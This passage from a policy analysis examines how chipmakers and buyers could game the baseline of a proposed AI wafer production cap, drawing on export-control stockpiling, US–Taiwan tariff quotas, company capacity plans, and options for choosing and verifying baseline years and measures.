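China's quarterly share of ASML's sales exaggerates the later part of the surge. ASML's sales to China fell by 13.6% in the first quarter of 2024, to €1.9 billion, but China's share rose because sales elsewhere fell faster. The TMTPost figures imply that ASML's total system sales dropped by almost a third in that quarter. Taiwan's share more than halved, according to Bloomberg's *China Is Still ASML’s Top Market Despite US Chip Equipment Curbs* (2024).

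Stockpiling also explains only part of the buying. ThePrint's *ASML expects US, Dutch export rules to hit China sales by 10-15%* (2024) reports that ASML expected the rules to reduce its potential sales to China by just 10–15% in 2024, so most of the machines Chinese customers wanted remained legal. Those customers may have feared stricter rules later, but they were also building many plants for older types of chip. heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that sales stayed high after the rules took effect, so the surge did not come only from orders booked the year before.

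Buyers could not have moved so fast by placing new orders alone, because lithography machines take a long time to build. ASML told analysts in October 2023 that it had previously filled fewer than half of its Chinese customers' orders. When customers elsewhere postponed deliveries, ASML could ship machines that Chinese firms had ordered earlier. A chipmaker that wanted to expand before a cap would also depend on its place in the queue for tools.

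Shortly before the end of 2023, the Dutch government partly revoked the export licence for two ASML models, which affected a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). Buyers who expect a licence to be revoked early have a reason to take delivery well before the official deadline.

These purchases earned no quota, so they were stockpiling rather than baseline gaming. But lithography machines also add production capacity. If a later cap used capacity as its baseline, firms could count these machines towards their baselines, whatever their reason for buying them.

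### AI chips and memory

In October 2022, the US barred Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators, from exporting its best AI chips to China. Nvidia then made a slower version, the A800, for the Chinese market. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new controls. They expected to receive about $1 billion worth that year and the rest in 2024.

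On 17 October 2023 the US extended its rules to the A800. The change was supposed to take effect after 30 days, but within a week officials told Nvidia to apply it at once, so the chips due in 2024 came under the new rule. Their buyers had days to take deliveries, compared with more than nine months for Chinese tool buyers.

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies had also been stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory since early that year in anticipation of US controls. Chinese customers accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024. The US announced the controls in December.

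In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence, without notice, for the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Some customers had probably ordered early out of caution, but Chinese demand for AI computing was also growing quickly, and the sales figures don't show how much each contributed.

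It is too early to tell whether buyers rushed to buy chips before the US rule of 19 November 2026 on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Chipmakers will not publish their accounts for that quarter until early 2027.

Chip buyers had no baseline to build, so all of these purchases were stockpiling too. If a cap were coming, however, the wafers a manufacturer made for customers' stockpiles would count towards its output, so one rush could increase both the customers' stocks and the manufacturer's baseline.

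### Tariff-free imports tied to planned plants

On 15 January 2026 the offices that handle relations between the United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on investment. Taiwanese technology companies would invest at least $250 billion in the US, and the US would treat their chips favourably under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* gives two multiples:

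- A company building new US chip capacity may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties during the "approved construction period".
- A company that has completed a project may import 1.5 times its new US capacity without paying them.

Imports above the quota would face a lower tariff rate than other companies' chips. The arrangement limits tariff-free imports rather than production, but it still gives companies a valuable quota based on their recorded capacity. In the earlier formula, where the quota is a fixed multiple *a* of the producer's own baseline, *a* would be 2.5 during construction and 1.5 afterwards. One company's larger plan doesn't reduce the other companies' quotas, so they have little reason to challenge it.

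Suppose a company plans a US plant for 20,000 wafers a month. The table compares an honest plan with an exaggerated one, using invented figures in wafers a month.

| Case | Tariff-free imports | Made in the US | Total free of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans 20,000, during construction | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Builds 20,000, after completion | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Plans 30,000, during construction | 75,000 | 0 | 75,000 |
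| Builds only 20,000, after completion | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |

If its plan is honest, the company can supply the same amount duty-free before and after the plant opens, because the new plant's output replaces the import quota the company loses. Delaying completion therefore doesn't increase that amount, but it could still save the company money if wafers cost more to make in the US than in Taiwan.

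The exaggerated plan lets the company import another 25,000 wafers a month tariff-free until the plant is finished. At a hypothetical price of $15,000 a wafer and a 15% duty on imports above the quota, that would save the company about $675 million a year. This assumes it has enough American customers to buy the extra wafers.

The word "approved" implies that officials would review projects before granting the quota. The fact sheet mentions no other check on plans, such as a limit on construction time or repayment if a plant turns out smaller than promised. Canpotex, by contrast, credited a potash mine's expansion only after the mine had produced at the higher rate or engineers had assessed it.

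The quota's unit is also unsettled. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, has described the quota as 2.5 times the amount invested, according to the Taiwanese news site SETN, whereas the US fact sheet refers to capacity. *Taiwan Secures Favorable US Tariff Terms as Semiconductor Investments Expand*, a January consultancy note by Hammond-Chambers, describes a quota for the materials and equipment that the US projects need. If the quota depended on the amount invested, a company could enlarge it by spending more on a plant without adding capacity.

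### A quota waiting for its tariff

The chip quotas had still not taken effect in late November 2026. In May the US government implemented part of the January memorandum, but *Implementing Certain Tariff-Related Elements of a Trade and Security Agreement* (Federal Register, 2026) covers car parts, wood products and aircraft components, not chips. That month Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her government would help companies negotiate their individual quotas and the products covered (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan seeks reassurances as U.S. weighs potential semiconductor tariffs*, 2026). The multiples may therefore be only a starting point for bargaining.

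In June Cheng said that Taiwan wanted to settle the quotas before any broad chip tariff began, and said of the tariff's timing, "the later the better", according to Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026). On 26 November she said that Washington had still not announced a rate, but that she expected no tariff on chips within the quota and one of 15% or less on chips above it (Epoch Times Taiwan, 2026).

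Until a broad tariff arrives, the quota saves companies very little. The US has taxed some advanced chips at 25% since January, but *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists seven exceptions, including chips for American data centres. Because of that exception, importers paid almost no duty on the $143.2 billion of processors they brought in between January and June 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). The Commerce Department report that could end the exception was due on 1 July, but the department had not published it by late August.

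Companies nevertheless have a reason to announce plans now. In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that firms producing in the US would pay no duty and that others should expect tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes the exemption as covering companies that "commit to" US manufacturing. If a commitment is enough, a company could qualify years before it makes chips in the US.

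Customers may also want chipmakers to plan larger expansions. The Financial Times reported that the administration was considering letting TSMC pass tariff exemptions to its US clients, in amounts that depended on how much TSMC expanded in the US. Jacobs names Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies that could benefit, in *Trump administration considers linking chip tariff exemptions to TSMC's US investment expansion*. TSMC could use any exemption quota beyond its own needs to attract or keep customers.

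### Have companies enlarged their plans?

In July, TSMC added $100 billion and four plants to its US plans, bringing the total to $265 billion and 12 facilities. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents this as a result of the January agreement, but the department has an interest in taking credit.

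Other evidence suggests that TSMC expanded for ordinary commercial reasons. It raised its commitment from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025, ten months before the agreement. When the agreement was announced, Malay Mail (2026) quoted a remark, apparently about TSMC, that "they just bought hundreds of acres" next to their existing site. Hammond-Chambers adds that TSMC's US plants had reportedly produced a higher proportion of working chips than expected, which made the company more confident about expanding. Demand for AI chips also far exceeded supply.

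No public evidence shows that any company has overstated its planned capacity or brought a project forward to obtain this quota. This is only weak evidence that none has, because no tariff is in force and companies are still negotiating their quotas. Clearer evidence of gaming would come later, if companies repeatedly extended construction or opened plants much smaller than they had promised.

The investment totals are a poor guide to capacity in the meantime. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026) reports that the memorandum sets no deadline for the $250 billion and that companies decide when to invest. Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026) reports that Taiwanese firms announced another $20 billion in September, on top of an earlier $35 billion. Kung said this money was part of the total Taiwan had already promised, not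 an addition to it.

The US goal also differs from Taiwan's forecast. Lutnick has said he wants 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain in the US. Taiwan's economics ministry projects that in 2036 about 80% of the most advanced chips will still come from Taiwan and the other 20% from the US. These figures measure different things, but a regulator who took the US goal as a forecast could credit companies with far more capacity than Taiwan expects them to build.

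### Duplicate orders in the chip shortage

Chip customers have exaggerated their needs even without a government quota. During the shortage of 2020–2022, some ordered more chips than they needed, or placed the same order with several suppliers and planned to cancel the extras. A fixed cap creates a similar incentive. If a supplier can meet only 60% of demand and fills the same fraction of every order, a customer that needs 600 chips gets 360 by ordering 600. It gets all 600 by ordering 1,000, provided nobody else changes their order. If every customer inflates its order by the same proportion, this customer gets 360 again, and total orders overstate real demand.

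Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told Time in 2021 that people were accumulating chips somewhere in the supply chain. He had his staff compare several kinds of data to find out which customers needed chips and which were stockpiling, and TSMC delayed orders that seemed less urgent.

Stockpiling accounted for only some of the large orders. The US Commerce Department surveyed the supply chain in late 2021 and found that the median buyer held less than five days' stock of the scarcest chips, down from 40 days in 2019. Many customers therefore had good reason to order more, and a foundry that treated every large order as inflated would have denied them chips they needed.

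Some foundries made customers pay for the capacity they reserved. GlobalFoundries, a US company that makes less advanced chips, used long-term contracts to commit customers to buying set volumes. Its 2021 share prospectus reported about $2.5 billion in advance payments and capacity reservation fees. When demand weakened in 2023, some customers had to pay for wafers they no longer wanted.

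## How chipmakers could respond if talks on an AI wafer cap began

If governments began to negotiate an AI wafer cap, chipmakers could raise their recorded AI wafer output within months by switching existing plants to AI chips, whereas a new plant would take years. Smaller producers would gain the most quota from each extra wafer, but TSMC has far more wafers that it could switch quickly. No such talks have begun, so these are predictions based on the companies' current positions and incentives.

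### Producers' positions in late 2026

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. The leading AI accelerators of 2025 came from 3- to 5-nanometre lines. The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC had about 90% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre capacity, and that these lines supplied 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for that year's chips. The four largest designers of AI accelerators (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used roughly 400,000 of those wafers, or about 12%. Most of the rest became processors for phones, PCs and servers.

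AI's share has since grown quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that AI-related wafers make up just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will reach 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's because they cover a single process and may include more kinds of chip.

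TSMC planned to spend $60–64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). About 70–80% of that was for advanced processes and 10–20% for packaging, testing and related work. TSMC had nearly 20 plants under construction and held about $126 billion in cash and securities, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of its October call. Analysts expected it to spend $75–90 billion in 2027.

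Samsung has plenty of money but a much smaller foundry business. It made an operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter, nearly all from chips, mainly memory (Xinhua, *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand*, 2026). Its foundry division had lost billions of dollars a year since 2022 because it had too few orders, according to Farooqui's *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years* (2026).

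Intel mostly makes its own CPUs, the general-purpose processors that AI data centres use alongside accelerators. Its manufacturing arm had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter, including sales to other parts of Intel (Xinhua, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*, 2026). The arm still lost $1.9 billion, and its programmes for outside customers were unfinished (Hsiao, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, 2026). Rapidus started a prototype line in Hokkaido in 2025 and has aimed for volume production in 2027, so it has almost no record of output.

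| Company | AI accelerators | Main source of money | Next advanced capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Nearly all the leading designs | Its own profits | 3-nanometre plants in Tainan and Arizona in 2027 |
| Samsung | Some, for US customers | Memory profits | First plant in Taylor, Texas, in 2027 |
| Intel | Few; mainly CPUs | Share sales and government support | More output from existing plants |
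| Rapidus | None in volume | Mostly the Japanese government | First volume production, planned for 2027 |

Advanced packaging is a separate constraint. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could package 35,000–40,000 wafers a month with its main method at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. DIGITIMES forecast in 2025 that this capacity would reach 88,000 a month by the end of 2026, or about 1.06 million a year. Demand may already have outgrown that forecast. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* cites estimates that AMD needs 130,000 packaging wafers in 2026, about 9% of total demand, and 530,000 in 2027, about 20%. Those figures imply total demand of roughly 1.4 million wafers in 2026 and 2.7 million in 2027.

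### How fast each kind of record could grow

The table gives the approximate time each response would take. The first row is inference, and the others rest on estimates or company schedules.

| Response | Time needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count more existing wafers as AI wafers | None, once the definition is known | Inference |
| Switch phone or PC wafers to accelerators | About 16 weeks from making the processors to shipping finished chips | Epoch AI |
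| Add packaging lines | Within a year | Capacity nearly doubled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| Install tools in a finished building | 15 months or more | TSMC's second Arizona plant |
| Build a plant and bring it to full output | Three to five years | TSMC |

A long negotiation would therefore give companies more ways to game the baseline than a short one. In the first six months, they could do little beyond changing how they used and described their existing capacity.

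### The first six months

The cheapest response would be to relabel wafers. The same 3-nanometre line can make accelerators, CPUs for AI servers, network chips and the bottom layer of high-bandwidth memory, all of which end up in AI data centres. An AI wafer cap as defined here covers only accelerators, but negotiators would have to agree on which chips the cap covers, and companies would lobby over that definition.

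Samsung and Intel would gain most from a broad definition of AI wafers. Samsung's foundry already sells memory base layers made on its 4-nanometre process. Intel's data centre and AI segment had revenue of $7.3 billion in the third quarter, most of it presumably from CPUs. If server CPUs counted, Intel's baseline would go from tiny to substantial without the company making any more wafers.

Switching real production to AI chips is the next quickest option. SemiAnalysis calculated that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for phones would allow about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. Phones were 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and memory prices have already weakened demand for cheaper phones and PCs. Intel could also have spare wafers. *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company expected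 PC sales to fall by 20% in the fourth quarter and the slump to last through at least the first half of 2027. But Intel would need accelerator designs that suited its manufacturing processes.

A foundry can't switch wafers to AI chips on its own, because its customers decide which chips to order. China's refrigerant makers, by contrast, could produce more gas whenever they liked. Chip designers would probably cooperate, though, since a coming cap would give them a reason to stockpile.

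TSMC currently tries to prevent such stockpiling. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in July that every customer tells him the truth about its needs, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth". TSMC therefore reduces their forecasts and checks the progress of data centres to make sure that its chips won't sit in storage. If stored chips earned the company a larger quota, it would have less reason to check.

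Storing unfinished chips would also be fairly cheap. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components in late 2025, while the processors cut from advanced wafers made up only 13–14%. A company could make and store the processors, then add the memory and packaging later. If the baseline counted wafers, stored processors would add as much to the company's quota as finished accelerators.

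Wafer starts are even easier to inflate, because a wafer full of defective chips counts as much as a good one. Suppose two plants each deliver 1,000 wafers' worth of working chips, but 80% of the chips work at one plant and 30% at the other. The first must start 1,250 wafers and the second about 3,330. If quotas were based on wafer starts, the second plant would have a claim to the larger quota.

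Companies with new processes already run many low-yield wafers to find and fix defects. An inspector would struggle to tell an honest trial run from one that a company had extended to build its record. Extending trial runs is probably the only way Rapidus could achieve a large increase within six months.

### From six to eighteen months

Packaging lines are the most useful addition in this period because they would let companies turn extra wafers into finished accelerators. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's competing packaging technology, since it would let customers buy more TSMC wafers. Intel is also constrained by an industry-wide shortage of the advanced substrates on which it mounts chips.

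Companies could also fill finished buildings with tools sooner than planned. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) shows how long that takes. Construction of the second Arizona plant was already complete in April 2026, but in October the company was still moving in and installing tools. It expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than it had previously forecast.

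The supply of tools limits how much faster any chipmaker could add capacity. TSMC said in April that it was trying to bring deliveries forward, and in October that supply was tight. An analyst on the July call said ASML had just announced that it would expand its capacity to make extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced kind, in 2028. Until then, a chipmaker could speed up mainly by taking machines that another had postponed, as Chinese buyers did in 2023.

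TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre wafers. This could earn it a larger quota without a new building if negotiators gave more credit for newer processes. If they counted all wafers at 5 nanometres and below equally, the conversion would not add to its baseline capacity.

A chipmaker can open a new plant sooner if the site is already prepared. In October TSMC said it would build an additional 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. That is much faster than its usual schedule, which suggests that some of the preparation was already done.

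### New plants

TSMC says a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. Samsung has a similar schedule for its second Taylor plant, where it planned to break ground by the end of 2026 and start mass production in 2030 (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to break ground on 2nd fab in Taylor*). Neither company could build a plant from scratch in time for a reference period that ended in 2028.

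A new plant could still help its owner if negotiators credited capacity under construction, as the US tariff plan for Taiwanese companies does. Even without that credit, the plant could give its owner bargaining leverage, because a government would find it hard to sign an agreement that left a half-built factory with no quota.

TSMC may have a quicker way to enlarge its baseline. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip plant project called Terafab, and TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of the capacity. Zheng (2026), writing for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, reports that TSMC insists on operating any plant involved. If wafers counted toward the operator's baseline, TSMC could raise its own with a plant that other companies had paid for.

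### What each company would gain

The companies' incentives can be compared with the sharing formula. Suppose the four make 100,000 AI wafers a month and the cap is also 100,000. The split below is invented, though TSMC's share is close to its share of advanced fabrication. It leaves out Chinese producers, which a real agreement would have to include.

| Company | Baseline (wafers a month) | Quota gained per extra wafer | Gain from adding 5,000 alone | Gain from growing 10% alone |
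|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 92,000 | 0.08 | 381 | 674 |
| Samsung | 6,000 | 0.94 | 4,476 | 561 |
| Intel | 1,500 | 0.985 | 4,690 | 148 |
| Rapidus | 500 | 0.995 | 4,738 | 50 |

If TSMC added 5,000 wafers to its baseline, its quota would rise by only 381 wafers, while the same addition would raise each other company's quota by at least 4,400. But 5,000 wafers is ten times Rapidus's assumed output. If each company instead increased its baseline by 10%, TSMC and Samsung would gain similar amounts of quota.

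If the three smaller companies each added 5,000 wafers a month, TSMC's quota would fall to 80,000 even though it had cut nothing. To keep its 92% share, it would have to add 172,500 wafers a month. That is more than half of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre output in 2025, so TSMC couldn't win back its share by building more capacity. It would do better to dispute its rivals' figures or press for a reference period that had already ended.

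Whether an extra accelerator wafer is worth making depends on how a company gets it. Suppose that switching a wafer from phone chips to accelerators costs a company $2,000 in lost profit, and that the reference period lasts one year. Raising the baseline by one wafer a month then costs $24,000. Suppose also that the cap has a 50% chance of taking effect, that it would create a quota rent of $5,000 a wafer for ten years, and that the discount rate is 10%. The expected value of the larger baseline is about $173,000 for Samsung but only $15,000 for TSMC, so Samsung would switch wafers and TSMC would not.

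TSMC's decision changes if a larger record also raises the cap. If the cap rose by half a wafer for each wafer added to the combined baseline, TSMC's expected gain would be about $100,000, four times the cost. TSMC would then have a strong reason to persuade negotiators that the world needs more AI chips.

New plants look much less attractive as a way to obtain quota. TSMC's $100 billion expansion in Arizona implies a cost of up to $25 billion a plant. At $25 billion, a plant making 25,000 wafers a month (an assumed figure) would cost $1 million per wafer of monthly capacity. The expected quota rent would cover less than a fifth of that, even for the smallest producer, and ordinary sales would have to pay for the rest.

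These calculations assume that the chipmaker keeps the quota rent, but it might not. Wei said TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it. If TSMC held its prices down under a cap, the companies that design AI chips would collect much of the rent. They would then have more reason than TSMC to inflate the record, which they could do by ordering more wafers.

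### Conflicting preferences over the cutoff date

TSMC would probably want shares of the cap to be based on output in 2025 or 2026, when it made nearly all AI accelerators. Samsung would prefer a baseline year of 2028 or later. Kwon (2026) reports in the Korean outlet iNews24 that Samsung expects its first Taylor plant to start up in 2027 and a large customer's new 2-nanometre product to enter production in the second half of that year. Intel would want time to finish its work for outside customers first, and Rapidus would want at least a year of commercial production first.

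A later date would help the smaller companies only if they grew faster than TSMC, which is far from certain. TSMC expects its annual 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. Samsung said the number of its 2-nanometre orders would more than double in 2026, but it started from a much lower level, and orders can take years to result in wafers.

TSMC's own interests also conflict. An early reference period would protect its share, but if negotiators based the total on the same years, the cap could leave many of its new plants without quota. TSMC might therefore argue for using old records to divide the cap and recent capacity to set its size. Its rivals could fairly point out the inconsistency.

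### Host governments

The governments negotiating a cap would also be funding some of the plants it covered. The United States awarded TSMC $6.6 billion and Samsung about $4.7 billion for American plants in 2024, and in 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in Intel. Japan has funded most of Rapidus. When asked in July about US support for Intel, Wei said TSMC had government support too.

Subsidies lower what a company pays to raise its baseline. If a government paid 35% of the cost of the $1 million of capacity in the example, the company's cost would fall to $650,000, still several times the expected quota rent. The subsidy alone would not make it worthwhile to build a plant just to gain quota, but it could make a plant that was already close to breaking even worth building.

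Governments may also accept losses that a company would not. Japan could pay Rapidus to run low-yield wafers because even a small quota would preserve its right to make advanced chips. The US government owns part of Intel, so it would benefit from rules that favoured Intel while helping to write them. South Korea and Taiwan would have similar reasons to defend their own companies, so bargaining between governments could matter as much as the companies' calculations.

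Existing subsidies can make ordinary construction look like baseline gaming. Under a 2025 law, a 35% US tax credit for chip plants covers projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. That gives Samsung a good reason to start building in Taylor by then, even if it doesn't expect a cap.

### Reasons to doubt a race

Advanced chip plants are close to full, unlike the half-idle refrigerant plants in China. Samsung expects demand to exceed its capacity at 8 nanometres and below in 2027, and TSMC describes a very large gap between supply and demand. In the short run, chipmakers could make more AI wafers mainly by making fewer wafers for other products.

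Chipmakers would also be switching many of these wafers to AI anyway. If AI takes 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2027, only 14% will be left to switch. Strong AI demand makes it cheap for chipmakers to game the baseline this way, but it also leaves them fewer wafers to do it with.

Memory may be the tightest limit on finished accelerators. Samsung said in July that it takes more than three years to build a memory plant and produce wafers, and that it expected no large increase in the industry's supply before 2028. Makers could shift ordinary memory production to high-bandwidth memory, but high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer capacity for the same amount of memory, according to The Decoder.

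Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory as in tight supply since 2023, but the worst shortage has shifted among them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging as the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025. On a January 2026 call, TSMC's management named its own wafer supply as the main constraint on AI, according to StatementDog's summary.

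A shortage of electric power seems a weaker objection for now. TSMC said in January that its large cloud customers had planned their power supplies five or six years earlier. In October it said its own teams had checked construction and power at US data centres and found the customers well prepared. Even a shortage would not stop a chipmaker from building a baseline, because stored chips use no power.

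TSMC has also been inconsistent about whether its rivals affect its plans. In April Wei said that the company adds capacity to meet customers' demand, "not because of our competitor". In July he said that TSMC always considers the competition, and in October he said that it did not want to leave business for others. A company that doesn't want to leave business for its rivals would probably also watch their quota claims.

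### When companies might delay investment

An expected cap could make a new plant less valuable. Suppose a plant is full, AI wafers make up 60% of its output, and a cap halves the number of AI wafers it can make. Unless the owner finds other orders, the plant will run at 70% of capacity. *The Reordering To AI/HPC*, from Creative Strategies, says that chip plants lose money below 75–80% of capacity. A company that thought such a cap was likely might wait to see the rules before spending $25 billion on a plant.

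The weakest companies would probably stop first. Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, making it more expensive to raise money by selling stock. Intel was expanding with $20 billion it had raised by selling new shares in August. Its share price then dropped about 16% in after-hours trading on 29 October, when it gave a disappointing forecast (Martin (2026), in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*). Another share sale would now raise less money, though the drop does not show that investors had lost faith in AI, because the forecast mainly reflected weak PC sales.

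TSMC and Samsung can pay for expansion from their profits. In October, TSMC kept its 2026 spending plan, but it declined to give a figure for 2027 and said it was planning that year's business prudently. If weaker companies paused investment, TSMC could therefore end up with an even larger share of capacity, even though smaller producers have more to gain from each extra wafer.

The details of the cap would influence which response prevailed.

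| Feature | Favours a race | Favours a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Reference period | Still open, or undecided | Already over |
| New plants | Could earn quota | Would get none |
| Size of the cap | Close to current output, or rising with it | Far below current output |
| Demand for other chips | Strong enough to fill plants later | Weak |
| Finance | High profits or subsidies | Falling share prices and costly loans |

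Both responses could happen at once. Companies might run more AI wafers through their existing plants to build a production record while postponing plants that would open after the cap. Output would then rise during the talks and grow more slowly afterwards. Postponing new plants would do little to reduce supply in the first 18 months, since the plants due to open by then are already under construction.

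### How much computing power a race could add

The estimate below assumes that a cap takes effect 18 months after talks begin. For simplicity, it also assumes that normal output is constant and that every wafer yields the same computing power. "Extra" accelerators are those that companies would not have made without the prospect of quotas. The percentages are judgements based on the limits described above.

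| Case | Extra output, months 1–6 | Extra output, months 7–18 | Total extra, in weeks of normal output | Share of 18 months' output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 2% | 1 | 1% |
| Middle | 2% | 8% | 5 | 6% |
| High | 5% | 20% | 12 | 15% |

In the low case, memory and packaging capacity is already fully used, so a race produces few extra accelerators. In the middle case, half of the 3-nanometre wafers that would otherwise go to non-AI products in 2027 are switched to AI. That would raise AI's share of 3-nanometre wafers from 86% to 93%, or 8% more AI wafers. The high case would require nearly all of the non-AI 3-nanometre wafers, some 2-nanometre wafers now meant for phones, and enough packaging and memory for all of them, so it is possible only if memory makers also take part.

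Recorded wafer starts could grow much more than the supply of usable chips. If companies started 8% more AI wafers throughout the 18 months but could finish only the extra accelerators in the low case, about five weeks' worth of processors would remain in storage. Unless the agreement also covered those processors, their owners could add memory and package them after the wafer cap began.

Ordinary growth would probably add far more computing power than baseline gaming. TSMC has projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. If output continued to grow at that rate, about 82% a year, monthly production would rise by about 35% during a six-month delay in the talks, more than the race would add even in the high case. A memory shortage could slow that growth before 2028,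 but it would also limit the race.

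## Choosing a baseline for an AI wafer cap

Chipmakers would gain little from racing to add capacity if their quotas were based on a past record they could no longer change. But TSMC made nearly all AI accelerators in the period that record would cover, so its rivals would resist using it. Negotiators would face this conflict in almost every part of the baseline rule, from which years count to how to treat half-built plants. The options for chips are inferences from other agreements and from how the industry works.

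### Which years count

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), signed that September, set limits for the main ozone-depleting gases based on each country's production and consumption in 1986, a year that was already over. Governments were less careful in December 1995, when they gave developing countries a baseline for the pesticide methyl bromide. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* sets it at the average for 1995–1998, so three of the four years had not yet begun.

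For AI wafers, the equivalent of the 1986 baseline would be the last full year before governments announced talks. If they did so in 2027, quotas would depend only on 2026 output, so a company couldn't earn more by raising production later. Customers could still stockpile, and companies could relabel their 2026 wafers afterwards unless negotiators defined "AI wafer" when they set the baseline year. Samsung, Intel and Rapidus would object to this baseline, and so would the governments that fund their plants.

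A baseline from the year of signing would be more up to date and fairer to newer producers. But it would let companies keep raising their baselines by expanding production during the talks, and those growing fastest would have a reason to prolong the talks.

An early baseline date works only if companies expect negotiators to keep it. In the earlier invented example, adding one AI wafer a month to Samsung's record cost $24,000 and was worth about $173,000, given an even chance of a cap. Samsung would still gain by switching wafers to AI if it saw more than a 14% chance that negotiators would abandon the early date.

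US fishery managers refused to move their control date for whiting. Chip negotiators could make their baseline year harder to change by naming it in the statement that opens the talks. They could also collect the companies' records for that year immediately, before anyone knew how much quota a company would get for each wafer.

They would also need a rule for stalled talks. For example, the date could lapse if governments stopped meeting for a year, and new talks would use the last full year before they began. This would keep the record from getting too old, but a company that did badly under the original date would want the talks to stall, and its government might be able to stall them.

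### One year or several

A single-year baseline is simple, but one disruption can distort it. Iran's three-month baseline period coincided with a blockade, and a chip plant could lose weeks of output to an earthquake or a bad batch of chemicals. Averaging over three years reduces this distortion. If Samsung can still change its output in all three years, averaging also triples the cost of raising its baseline by one wafer a month, from $24,000 to $72,000.

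Letting each company choose its best year as its baseline protects companies that had a bad year. But in a fast-growing industry, the latest year is nearly always the best. If the options included years that had not yet ended, companies could concentrate their gaming in the last one, much as they would under a signing-year baseline.

When output is growing, an ordinary average also gives the latest year more weight. If industry output rises from 100,000 wafers a month to 125,000 and then 160,000, the third year accounts for 42% of the three-year total. Negotiators could weight the years equally by averaging each company's yearly share instead of its output. That would help a company whose share was falling, as TSMC's might be, and hurt rivals that were catching up. Rapidus would gain little from any average of past years.

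### What to measure

Companies could inflate any of the likely measures, though some would be easier to check than others.

| Measure | How a company could inflate it | Records that could expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | Start wafers that will yield mostly defective chips | Packaging and sales records |
| Good chips shipped | Ship chips early to a cooperative customer's warehouse | Customer receipts, memory deliveries |
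| Computing power shipped | Rate chips at speeds they can't sustain | Tests on chips taken from customers |
| Installed tools | Install machines and leave them idle | Electricity use, maintenance records |
| Audited capacity | Assume few defects and little downtime | Tool deliveries, past output, electricity use |

Tool deliveries are probably the best outside check on capacity. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Its delivery records would therefore limit how much advanced capacity a company could plausibly claim. Electricity use can show whether a plant is running, but not whether its wafers are for phones or AI, or whether the chips work.

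Inspectors could check a foundry's reported processor shipments against the amount of high-bandwidth memory its customers had bought. Each model of accelerator needs a known amount of this memory, and two or three companies make most of it. If the foundry reported shipping far more processors than the memory could equip, someone would probably be storing unfinished chips or reporting false figures.

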